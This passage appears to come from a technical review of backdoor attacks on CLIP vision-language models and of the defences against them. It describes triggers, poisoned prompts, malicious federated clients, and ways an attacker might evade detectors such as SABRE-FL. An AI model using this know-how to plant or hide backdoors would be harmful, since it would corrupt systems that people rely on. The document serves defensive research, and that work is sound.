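Further training on clean images does little to remove prompt-tuning BadCLIP, on seen or unseen classes. Bai and colleagues tried three repairs of this kind on a Caltech101 model, and the trigger still worked on at least 86% of images from unseen classes after each one. They appear to be the only researchers who have tested a repair and reported results for seen and unseen classes separately. Other researchers have almost eliminated backdoors in CLIP's encoders by training prompts, but this protection doesn't always extend to new class names.

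### Three repairs of a prompt-tuned model

Plain fine-tuning, the simplest of the three repairs, continues training on clean data. FT-SAM does the same but looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly, to try to remove the backdoor. CleanCLIP adds a second loss that trains the encoders to tell images apart by their content.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, seen | ASR, seen | Clean accuracy, unseen | ASR, unseen |
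|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| CleanCLIP | 97.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 97.5% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| FT-SAM | 96.1% | 99.1% | 95.5% | 97.8% |

CleanCLIP lowered ASR by 10.5 points on seen classes and 12.6 on unseen ones, so its small protective effect extended to unseen classes. The other two repairs had almost no effect. Even after CleanCLIP, ASR on unseen classes was 97% of ASR on seen classes.

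All three repairs raised clean accuracy on unseen classes by about two points, above the 94.0% that untuned CLIP gets with hand-written prompts. This is unexpected because tuning on the seen half of the classes usually lowers accuracy on the unseen half. The clean data used for the repairs may therefore have included the unseen classes, in which case only the attacker had not trained on them. Bai and colleagues don't specify which data they used, or whether the repairs changed the encoders, the meta-network or both.

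The attack's designers ran the test on only one dataset, and they had little reason to search for the settings at which each defence works best. Training on clean images had a larger effect in the control for Jindal and colleagues' repair, but the attack still worked on about 85% of images from seen classes.

Bai and colleagues also tried Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), which needs no data and removes parts of a network instead of retraining it. CLP estimates how strongly each channel can react to a small change in its input, then removes channels whose estimate is more than $u$ standard deviations above their layer's average. On Caltech101, CLP removed the backdoor only at settings that also greatly reduced clean accuracy. The paper gives these settings as $u>3$, probably a mistake for $u<3$, because a smaller $u$ prunes more channels.

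Pruning the encoders was unlikely to work here, because prompt-tuning BadCLIP leaves them unchanged. Any sensitive channel in them is also in the public CLIP model and may be needed for ordinary images. Instead of repairing the model, a customer who suspects this attack can more simply check that the encoders match the public ones, discard the prompt and meta-network, and tune new ones on their own images. If the backdoor is in the encoders, this works only if the customer can replace them too.

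### Why clean images leave the trigger working

CleanCLIP fine-tunes both encoders on clean image-caption pairs. It keeps CLIP's contrastive loss and adds a loss within each type of data. For images, it makes an altered copy of every picture in the batch, for example by rotating or recolouring it, and trains the encoder to match each picture with its own copy. If $v_i$ is the vector of picture $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ is the vector of its copy, the image part of the added loss is

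$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot\tilde v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot\tilde v_j/\tau)}$$

The text part does the same with captions and reworded copies of them.

*CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) explains why training each picture to resemble only its own copy helps against some triggers. Preset triggers gather the poisoned images into a separate cluster, and this training breaks it up. With dual-embedding BadCLIP, the triggered images lie among real images of the target class, so there is no separate cluster to break up.

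Further training weakens some backdoors much less than others. In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested plain fine-tuning and CleanCLIP as baselines against seven backdoors in CLIP's encoders. The average attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet was 85.2% without a defence, 46.8% after fine-tuning and 30.5% after CleanCLIP. Against dual-embedding BadCLIP, however, ASR was still 95.68% after fine-tuning and 94.44% after CleanCLIP.

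A more general problem is that training on clean images gives the model no direct reason to change its response to triggered ones. A backdoored model already classifies clean images well, so the loss is low from the start. The meta-network in CoCoOp gives a simple example. It passes the image vector $f(x)$ through 32 hidden units, and unit $j$ outputs

$$h_j=\max\big(0,\;w_j\cdot f(x)+b_j\big)$$

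Suppose a unit's output is positive only when the trigger is present. On clean images, its output and slope are both zero, so the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are also zero. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore doesn't change those weights. A real backdoor probably shares some units with ordinary image features, which would explain why fine-tuning on clean images weakens it at all.

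Training a different set of parameters isn't enough by itself to remove the backdoor. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He et al., 2024) added learned vectors to the image encoder of a model with the dual-embedding BadCLIP backdoor and trained them on clean ImageNet images. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 99.83% to 96.66%. An effective defence therefore has to imitate the trigger, find real examples of it, or make the encoder less sensitive to patterns irrelevant to classification.

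### Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning

Kong and colleagues' method, Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), imitates the trigger and learns a separate prompt for each class while keeping both encoders frozen. With four context vectors per class, each with 512 numbers, it learns about two million numbers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a thousand times as many as for a single shared prompt.

The defender has 16 clean, labelled images per class but doesn't know the trigger or the target. For each image, CBPT takes the wrong class with the highest similarity as a stand-in for the target. It then looks for noise $\delta$ that moves the image towards a real picture of that class and away from where it started, by minimising

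$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x_{\text{pos}})\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{pos}}$ is the stand-in-class picture whose vector is farthest away. Choosing the farthest picture made the repair more effective against dual-embedding BadCLIP, leaving an ASR of 0.54%, compared with 7.61% for a random picture and 24.71% for the closest.

After ten steps of this search, CBPT adjusts the prompts on both the clean and the noisy image using three losses. The first raises the probability of the correct label for both images, the second lowers the probability of the stand-in class for the noisy image, and the third keeps the noisy image's probabilities close to the clean image's. Training uses only the first loss for five epochs, then alternates between the search and the adjustment.

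Across the seven attacks, CBPT reduced average ASR from 85.17% to 0.39%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 58.9%. Longer prompts lowered clean accuracy. With BadNets, increasing the number of context vectors per class from one to sixteen reduced clean accuracy from 60.56% to 55.77% and ASR from 0.82% to 0.23%.

CBPT's success is somewhat surprising because it never identifies the real target. The target in these attacks was "banana", but the closest wrong class for a picture of a retriever is probably another dog. Kong and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that this kind of noise affects the features in a similar way to a backdoor trigger. The prompts may also learn something more general, such as giving a class a high score only when the image vector is close to those of real pictures of that class.

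The strength of the noise is also unclear. The paper limits the noise's Euclidean norm to 6/255. If that limit applies to the whole image, the noise can be only about 1/150 the size of prompt-tuning BadCLIP's by the same measure, so Kong and colleagues may have measured the limit differently.

CBPT's protection depends on the class names. The image encoder is frozen and still has the backdoor, so CBPT can only change the text vectors. It has to move the target class's vector away from the vectors of triggered images or move the other classes' vectors towards them.

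If a customer adds "plantain" to the list, it has no learned prompt, so the customer has to write one by hand. If CBPT worked mainly by moving "banana" away from triggered images, a triggered picture of a plantain may still get the right label. If it worked mainly by moving the other trained classes closer to those images, "plantain" won't have been moved, and the picture may be labeled "banana". On a list made up entirely of new names, all the prompts are hand-written, so the classifier is the same as before the repair. If the attacker's target is one of those names, the backdoor works as well as it did then.

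Kong and colleagues tested CBPT on four variants of ImageNet with different kinds of images. On newly collected photographs, its ASR was only 0.12 points higher than on the original test set, compared with increases of 3.31 points for plain fine-tuning and 2.55 for CleanCLIP. But these variants keep ImageNet's class names, so every class still had its own learned prompt. Nobody appears to have tested CBPT on held-out classes. A simple test would be to train the prompts on half of ImageNet's classes and use hand-written prompts for the other half, once with the target class in the trained half and once with it in the other.

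A single learned prompt for all classes would at least give new class names some of the defender's context. It is doubtful that this would protect them, because a defence in a fixed prompt might overfit to the class names used in training, as backdoors in fixed prompts seem to do.

### Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning

Zhang and colleagues change the image vector instead. Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (RVPT) inserts 50 learned vectors into each layer of the image encoder except the first few and freezes all the original weights. The learned vectors make up 0.27% of the model's parameters.

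As in CBPT, the defender needs 16 clean images per class. RVPT trains the learned vectors with the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, and a second loss that pushes the encoder's features away from what they were:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\frac{2}{L-D}\sum_{d=D+1}^{L}\cos\big(c^{d},\,\sigma^{d}\big)$$

Here $c^d$ is the encoder's summary of the image at layer $d$ with the learned vectors, $\sigma^d$ is the same summary without them, $L$ is the number of layers and $D$ is 3. The second loss falls as the new features become less like the old ones. The classification loss stops the encoder from discarding features it needs to recognise the training classes. Nothing preserves features that don't help with those classes, including the response to a trigger.

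To check this explanation, Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between an image's features before and after a small change to the image. The similarity was much lower in CLIP's deeper layers than in a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet. They think CLIP's varied training data teaches it many features irrelevant to any one task, which a trigger can exploit. RVPT raised the similarity, but it stayed low when the same vectors were learned without the second loss.

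On ImageNet, RVPT reduced ASR to 0.11% or less for five attacks and to 2.76% for dual-embedding BadCLIP, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. With the dual-embedding trigger present, the repaired model classified 53.90% of images correctly, close to the 55.34% of a model that never had a backdoor. A model repaired with CleanCLIP classified only 4.25% correctly. With one clean image per class, RVPT brought ASR close to zero for BadNets and Blended, but it took eight per class to bring ASR below 5% for dual-embedding BadCLIP.

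RVPT should extend to new names more easily than CBPT, because its learned vectors stay in the image encoder whichever class names are used. If these vectors shrink the shift that the trigger causes in the image vector, they also shrink the target class's advantage over every other class name. But they may not do so on images of classes that weren't in the defender's data.

In the first of two tests that partly answer this, Zhang and colleagues left the target class out of the defender's training images. ASR stayed at or below 0.33% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet on three datasets, and at 3.39% for dual-embedding BadCLIP on ImageNet. A defender therefore doesn't need images of the target class. But the training data included all the other classes, so the triggered test images came from classes the defender had trained on.

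In the second test, they trained the learned vectors on ImageNet and tested them on two other datasets. The table compares the resulting ASR with that of the undefended model and of RVPT trained on each dataset's own classes:

| Test dataset | Attack | No defence | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | BadNets | 91.38% | 0.00% | 2.32% |
| Caltech101 | Blended | 92.69% | 0.00% | 0.61% |
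| Caltech101 | WaNet | 63.21% | 0.08% | 1.80% |
| OxfordPets | BadNets | 86.83% | 0.30% | 2.86% |
| OxfordPets | Blended | 99.80% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| OxfordPets | WaNet | 87.97% | 1.59% | 2.49% |

Most of RVPT's protection remained when the dataset changed. This is the best available evidence that a repair can extend beyond the classes used for it. However, many of the test classes aren't really new, because ImageNet includes many of the dog breeds in OxfordPets and both target classes, "accordion" for Caltech101 and "samoyed" for OxfordPets. The test also leaves out dual-embedding BadCLIP, the attack RVPT defends against least well.

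RVPT was less effective against dual-embedding BadCLIP on unfamiliar kinds of images. When RVPT was trained on ImageNet, ASR was 6.75% on paintings and other renditions of ImageNet's classes and 12.84% on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A.

RVPT can also reduce accuracy on new classes, because the features it discards as useless for the training classes may be the ones needed to recognise others. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by three to four points on Caltech101 and from about 31% to 17% on ImageNet-A, compared with the undefended model. Training on more varied classes would probably reduce this drop, but it might also preserve more of the features a trigger can use.

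RVPT also worked without a list of class names. Zhang and colleagues put a backdoored CLIP encoder into LLaVA, a model that writes captions, and the trigger made it mention the target in 95.12% of captions. RVPT reduced this to zero, while CleanCLIP reduced it to 23.03%. But the captions got worse under RVPT. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written captions, fell from 6.22 to 4.51.

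Neither paper tests its defence on prompt-tuning BadCLIP. RVPT might work, since the trigger can affect the meta-network only through the image vector. But RVPT would also change the vectors of clean images, and the meta-network might produce poor prompts for them unless the defender retrained it.

### Other repairs of the encoders

CleanerCLIP strengthens CleanCLIP by adding false captions to its training. In each round, Xun and colleagues pick 1,000 clean pairs, or 3,000 against dual-embedding BadCLIP. They shorten each caption to its main subject, verb and object, then make a false version by replacing a noun, verb or adjective. Training moves the image's embedding towards the true version's and away from the false one's.

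This reduced the attack success rate of dual-embedding BadCLIP to 17.85%. With CleanCLIP, the rate was 69.87% in the same study. Clean accuracy fell from 58.77% to 51.29%, about the same loss as with CleanCLIP.

Token-level unlearning uses real poisoned examples. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, assume that the defender still has the training data, including the poisoned pairs. Their method has four steps:

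1. Use a clean CLIP model to find the 1% of pairs whose images and captions match worst.
2. Train the backdoored model further so that it overfits to these pairs, which strengthens the backdoor.
3. Use the overfitted model to pick the pairs that now match best. From a dataset of 500,000, this gives about 71.
4. Combine every selected image with every selected caption, and train the original backdoored model to lower their similarity. Do the same with captions cut down to the words that contribute most to the match.

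The last step, shortening the captions, gives the method its name, but finding the poisoned pairs seems to matter more. Without the shortened captions, the method still cut ASR to 0.01% for BadNets and 0.16% for Blended. An older method that unlearns all the suspicious pairs, at least 70% of which are clean, left the BadNets ASR at 89.63% and lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. So fewer than a hundred well-chosen examples did more to remove the backdoor than large amounts of clean data. A customer who receives only a finished model can't use this method, but can use a reconstructed trigger for a similar purpose.

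The studies of these four defences used the same amount of poison and the same target, "banana", as the BadCLIP++ study. The first number in each cell is the ASR in percent on ImageNet after the named defence, and the second is the ASR after CleanCLIP in the same study. The TrojVQA attack puts a trigger in both the image and the text.

| Attack | CBPT | RVPT | CleanerCLIP | Token-level unlearning |
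|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.08 / 19.40 | 0.05 / 23.79 | 0.45 / 1.88 | 0.00 / 14.60 |
| Blended | 0.32 / 8.11 | 0.02 / 0.25 | 12.84 / 13.29 | 0.08 / 2.24 |
| SIG | 0.97 / 18.35 | – | 1.41 / 10.06 | 0.27 / 48.48 |
| SSBA | 0.17 / 0.65 | 0.01 / 15.62 | 1.06 / 3.87 | 4.33 / 15.53 |
| WaNet | 0.35 / 26.47 | 0.03 / 11.10 | 0.15 / 0.53 | – |
| TrojVQA | 0.27 / 45.78 | 0.11 / 85.64 | – | 0.00 / – |
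| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 0.54 / 94.44 | 2.76 / 89.70 | 17.85 / 69.87 | – |

Dual-embedding BadCLIP survives CleanCLIP best in all three studies that include it, and also survives RVPT and CleanerCLIP best. The other triggers have no consistent order. SSBA survives unlearning best, perhaps because its varying pattern is the hardest to pick out of the data.

CleanCLIP's results vary so much between studies that it makes sense to compare defences only within a study. After CleanCLIP, the ASR of BadNets ranges from 1.88% to 23.79%, although the attack and the amount of poison are nominally the same. The image encoder explains only part of this, because the CBPT study reported 19.40% and the CleanerCLIP study reported 1.88%, both with a ResNet-50.

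A backdoor can also remain partly active when its ASR among 1,000 class names is low. After CleanerCLIP, the Blended trigger made "banana" the top answer for 12.84% of images but put it among the top ten for 46.72%. A customer who uses only a few dozen of ImageNet's class names, including the target, could therefore see a higher ASR than the published one.

EftCLIP, the most recent of these encoder repairs, comes from *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025). The method compares the objects that a poisoned CLIP model identifies in a picture with those that a separate image-segmentation model can locate. If CLIP identifies an umbrella and the segmentation model can't locate one, "umbrella" may be the backdoor's target label. EftCLIP then uses CleanCLIP's procedure to tune CLIP on clean image-caption pairs, chosen to give more weight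 to the affected labels.

EftCLIP lowered the ASR only slightly more than CleanCLIP did. On a model trained from scratch on three million pairs, EftCLIP reduced the ASR of BadNets from 99.94% to 9.70%, compared with 10.60% for CleanCLIP. WaNet had the highest ASR after EftCLIP, at 12.30%, while two other attacks with visible patches ended at 8.43% and 9.32%. The model classified only about 19% of clean ImageNet images correctly, so these results may not apply to a stronger one. On OpenAI's CLIP, the ASR was 13.87% after EftCLIP and 17.00% after CleanCLIP.

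CleanerCLIP, token-level unlearning and EftCLIP all train on web captions and test on ImageNet's class names. Their repairs therefore carry over, as the attacks do, to class names that the defender didn't use as training labels. But the captions surely mention many of the same objects, and no test of these repairs appears to exclude any class from the defender's data.

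## Filtering poisoned data, clients and inputs

A defender can leave the trained model unchanged and try to filter out triggered images by scanning the training data, rejecting suspicious contributions to shared training, or checking each image at test time. Which filter can help depends on the attacker. In prompt-tuning BadCLIP, the malicious provider adds the trigger during training and the customer's images are clean, so only a test-time filter can help. Three such filters detected that attack well in one small test, but nobody has tested them separately on seen and unseen classes.

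### Scanning a dataset before training

Token-level unlearning already includes a kind of scan, since it uses a clean CLIP model to find images whose captions don't match. *Proactive Adversarial Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2024) checks only the image. It tunes a clean CLIP model with CoOp's method, using only two class names, "clean" and "backdoored". Training adjusts three context vectors, which start as the words "a photo of", until triggered images match the "backdoored" prompt better than the "clean" one.

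The training images come from CIFAR-10 or from GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Half are clean and half have one of five types of trigger. The test uses a sixth type, again with equal numbers of clean and triggered images, so guessing would give 50%. In a follow-up, Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, in *Prompt-Conditioned Vision-Language Models for Detecting Unseen Backdoor Images*, add a meta-network, as in CoCoOp. The table gives the accuracy of both detectors on the trigger left out of training:

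| Trigger left out | CIFAR-10, fixed prompt | CIFAR-10, image-conditioned | GTSRB, fixed prompt | GTSRB, image-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan watermark | 96.10% | 98.41% | 94.89% | 98.49% |
| Trojan square | 96.44% | 98.62% | 95.72% | 97.41% |
| Faint noise (ℓ2-inv) | 93.85% | 88.40% | 94.41% | 74.20% |
| Sparse changes (ℓ0-inv) | 96.45% | 98.05% | 86.99% | 79.98% |
| BadNets square | 75.45% | 83.24% | 85.03% | 69.13% |
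| BadNets scattered pixels | 58.89% | 63.03% | 60.42% | 59.71% |
| **Average** | 86.20% | 88.29% | 86.24% | 79.82% |

(The follow-up gives its averages as 88.79% and 79.15%, which don't match its own six figures.)

The image-conditioned detector is slightly better on CIFAR-10 and clearly worse on traffic signs. It also uses a different version of CLIP and different learning rates, so the meta-network may not be the cause of these differences. Learning the context matters, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 50% and 54% when the words "a photo of" were left unchanged.

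These triggers are not entirely new to the detector, because the six types form three related pairs. For example, when the Trojan watermark is left out of training, the detector still trains on the Trojan square. Scattered pixels are the hardest to detect, which suggests that SIBA's sparse pattern would also be hard for the detector to catch.

The detector uses the same two class names whatever classes the images show, but its accuracy varies with those classes. When Stein and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on traffic signs, its average accuracy on new triggers was about 74%. When they trained it on traffic signs and tested it on CIFAR-10, the average was about 75%. This is the closest test of whether the detector works on unseen classes, although the kind of image changes too.

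An accuracy of 86% may not be enough to clean a large dataset. Suppose a dataset has 500,000 images, 1,500 of them poisoned, and the detector is right about 86% of both the clean and the poisoned images. It would remove about 70,000 clean images and miss 210 poisoned ones. The attack might still work with 210, since 75 were enough in the CleanCLIP study, though about 50 were too few in Sun and colleagues' tests.

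### A shared prompt with malicious clients

In federated learning, several clients train one model without sharing their data. With prompt tuning, a server sends the current prompt to every client, each client tunes it on its own images, and the server averages the results:

$$\mathbf{p}^{(r+1)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{p}_i^{(r)}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_i^{(r)}$ is the prompt that client $i$ returns in round $r$, and $N$ is the number of clients. A malicious client can return a backdoored prompt, and averaging then passes part of the backdoor on to every client.

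*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacks a fixed prompt. The malicious clients train the prompt and a noise trigger together, then privately average their triggers so that they all use the same one. The noise can change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, twice the limit in prompt-tuning BadCLIP.

In one of their set-ups, each client has images from a different set of classes. The average ASR over eight datasets was 88.0% with a ViT encoder, compared with 82.9% when all clients had the same mix of classes. Zhang and colleagues don't separate the attackers' classes from the others, but the overall ASR sets a lower limit. If malicious clients hold a share $q$ of the test classes and the overall ASR is $A$, the ASR on the other classes is at least

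$$\frac{A-q}{1-q}$$

as long as each class has about the same number of test images. The highest share of malicious clients in their tests was 40%. If they held 40% of the classes, the trigger would still work on at least 92% of images from the other clients' classes on Flowers102, where $A$ is 95.45%. On OxfordPets, which had the lowest ASR, the limit would be 47%.

The classes here are new only to the attackers. Other clients train the shared prompt on them, and the attackers may know their names. The result therefore may not contradict Bai and colleagues' finding that, with a fixed prompt, the trigger worked on almost no images of unseen classes. If the attackers' label list includes the names of the classes new to them, training can raise the target's score above theirs without any images of those classes. The stronger noise may also help by moving the image vector further. A test of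 carry-over in the sense used for CLIP would have to leave some classes out of every client's data.

Defences that compare the clients' updates gave inconsistent results. With the ViT encoder, one defence, which combines several similarity measures, reduced ASR to 2.07% on DTD but left it at 87.82% on Flowers102. With a ResNet-50, it left ASR above 95% on four of five datasets.

### SABRE-FL

Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025), in *SABRE-FL*, filter the clients by looking at image vectors instead of prompts. Their attack follows prompt-tuning BadCLIP, with a quarter of the clients malicious and a separate noise trigger for each. The defence has four steps:

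1. Before shared training starts, the server adds learned noise to some Caltech101 images and passes clean and triggered images through CLIP's frozen image encoder.
2. It trains a small network with 128 hidden units to tell the two kinds of vector apart.
3. In each round, every client sends the vectors of its training images along with its prompt. The server computes the average detector output for each client.
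4. The server discards the prompts of the $m$ clients with the highest averages, where $m$ is the assumed number of malicious clients, and averages the rest.

The next table compares the ASR under this and other defences. Norm bounding limits the size of each update, while the median and trimmed mean reduce the influence of extreme values. FLAME groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise.

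| Defence | Flowers102 | OxfordPets | DTD | FGVCAircraft | Food101 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 16.3% | 34.8% | 93.9% | 20.6% | 41.5% |
| Norm bounding | 22.0% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 86.2% | 17.2% | 37.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 12.3% | 5.6% | 31.0% | 83.1% | 6.4% | 27.7% |
| Median | 10.4% | 5.3% | 28.1% | 79.4% | 5.5% | 25.7% |
| FLAME | 3.8% | 7.8% | 8.7% | 16.4% | 3.2% | 8.0% |
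| SABRE-FL | 1.1% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 4.4% |

SABRE-FL had the lowest ASR on all five datasets and barely changed clean accuracy. Its detector was more than 90% accurate on these datasets, even though it was trained only on Caltech101. Training it on Flowers102 instead worked about as well. The noise therefore seems to leave a similar trace in the image vector across classes, which helps the defender as well as the attacker.

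The detector's accuracy also supports the idea that CoCoOp's meta-network can distinguish triggered images from clean ones, even though their vectors overlap in Jindal and colleagues' plots. The detector is a similarly small network, and it did so on datasets it wasn't trained on.

SABRE-FL does much worse when clients hold different classes. Khan and colleagues vary this with a parameter called $\alpha$. At 0.9 the classes are spread fairly evenly over the clients, and at 0.1 most of a client's images come from a few classes. These are the ASRs on the two datasets with the largest failures:

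| $\alpha$ | FGVCAircraft, no defence | FGVCAircraft, SABRE-FL | Food101, no defence | Food101, SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.7% | 0.1% | 36.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.7 | 85.0% | 33.0% | 14.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 85.7% | 4.4% | 36.1% | 33.2% |
| 0.3 | 86.7% | 83.9% | 71.6% | 19.9% |
| 0.1 | 81.3% | 89.6% | 56.7% | 37.3% |

One likely reason is that the detector makes more mistakes on some classes than on others. These mistakes raise every client's average equally if all clients have the same classes, but if one honest client has most of the difficult classes, its average can exceed a malicious client's, and the server then discards the honest client's prompt. The defence is therefore least reliable when the attacker's classes differ most from everyone else's, which is the case closest to carry-over.

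Client selection errors also seem to matter in larger groups. With 32 clients, ASR under SABRE-FL was 24.7% on FGVCAircraft and 14.1% on DTD. The OxfordPets and DTD figures are identical to those from a separate test in which the server deliberately kept two malicious clients, so the filter may have missed two here as well.

A more basic weakness is that the server has to trust the vectors it receives. A malicious client could train its prompt on triggered images but send the vectors of clean ones. Khan and colleagues don't test this, although their attacker controls the client's device. They test only noise triggers, so warp or patch triggers might get past the detector.

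### Checking each image at test time

Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, check an image by changing the text and measuring how its similarity scores respond. For each class, GPT-4 writes several descriptions, such as the colour and fins of a goldfish. It also writes a short unrelated sentence to put after the class name, for example about sunlight on a city street. If $b_j$ is the average vector of the descriptions of class $j$, scaled to length one, and $r_j$ is the vector of the altered prompt, the image's score is

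$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[f(x)\cdot b_j-f(x)\cdot r_j\big]$$

A clean image is normally more similar to the descriptions than to the altered prompts. If its average similarities are 0.20 and 0.15, the differences over 1,000 class names add up to a score of 50. A triggered image might have similarities of 0.17 and 0.16, for a score of 10. BDetCLIP flags images that score below a threshold, which the defender sets at the lowest score in a small set of clean images.

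Niu and colleagues suggest that triggered images react less because their vectors contain less information about what the picture shows. This makes sense for a backdoor in the image encoder, because poisoned captions train the encoder to respond to a patch unrelated to fins or colours. That response replaces part of the normal description of the image.

The results support this for preset triggers. On ImageNet, BDetCLIP's average AUROC was between 0.946 and 0.975 for three target classes, where guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.959 on Food101 and 0.983 on Caltech101. But it was only 0.694 against dual-embedding BadCLIP. That attack moves triggered images close to real pictures of bananas, so their vectors probably respond to changes in the text much as those of real banana pictures would.

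The comparison includes three older filters that change the image instead of the text. STRIP overlays other pictures and checks whether the answer stays the same. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and does the same check. TeCo applies corruptions such as blur, fog and compression and measures how consistently the answer withstands them. On ImageNet, TeCo was the best of the three, with average AUROCs of 0.881 to 0.945, but it took more than ten hours to check 50,000 images, while BDetCLIP took about three minutes.

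The order changes for prompt-tuning BadCLIP, which Niu and colleagues tested on Caltech101 with "Face" as the target:

| Filter | AUROC |
|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.987 |
| BDetCLIP, modified | 0.977 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.976 |
| TeCo | 0.428 |

TeCo did slightly worse than guessing. The faint noise may be so fragile that every corruption removes it at about the same strength, leaving no inconsistency to measure. STRIP's success suggests that the noise does survive an overlay. But Zhang and colleagues found that STRIP couldn't separate clean from triggered images in their federated attack, so STRIP doesn't detect learned noise in general. It might also fail on Jindal and colleagues' exact-trigger variant, which is trained to ignore altered copies of the trigger.

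BDetCLIP's reasoning doesn't carry over easily to an image-conditioned prompt. The prompt-tuning BadCLIP attack leaves the image encoder unchanged, and Bai and colleagues found that triggered images remained separable by class. The image vectors therefore still contain information about the picture, and ordinary descriptions might not reveal the trigger.

To adapt the method, Niu and colleagues kept the descriptions as they were but added the learned context to the altered prompts. If the meta-network computes that context afresh for each image, the score becomes

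$$\Omega(x)=f(x)\cdot\Big(\sum_j b_j-\sum_j r_j(x)\Big)$$

The trigger can now change $r_j(x)$ as well as $f(x)$. The high AUROC may therefore come from text that reacts strongly to the trigger, which is the opposite of the original explanation. The test description is somewhat unclear because it refers to the learned prompt as the trigger, but the actual trigger is noise in the image. Repeating the test with the learned context held fixed would show which effect matters.

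### What each filter needs

The filters ask for different things from the defender:

| Filter | Class names | Clean images | Example triggers | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues' detectors | No | Yes, for training | Yes, several types | – |
| SABRE-FL | No | Yes, from any suitable dataset | Yes, learned noise | Honest image vectors and the number of malicious clients |
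| BDetCLIP | Yes | A few, for the threshold | No | A language model to write the texts |
| STRIP | No | Yes, for the overlays | No | The model's predictions |

BDetCLIP depends most directly on the label list but is easy to update. When a customer adds "lynx", a language model can describe a lynx without any pictures. The threshold also needs to change with the length of the list, because the score is a sum over all the names. In the example above, cutting the list from 1,000 names to 100 would lower the clean image's score from 50 to 5, so a threshold of 30 would flag every image. Dividing the score by the number of names would mostly fix this.

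The two kinds of trained detector need no update when only the class names change, because they detect the trigger rather than the class. However, they may flag clean pictures of new classes or miss triggers in them. STRIP also needs no new text or training, but it relies on the trigger still producing the target class after the list of names changes. If a new name sometimes scores higher than the target once another picture is laid over the image, STRIP could miss a trigger that works on the original image.
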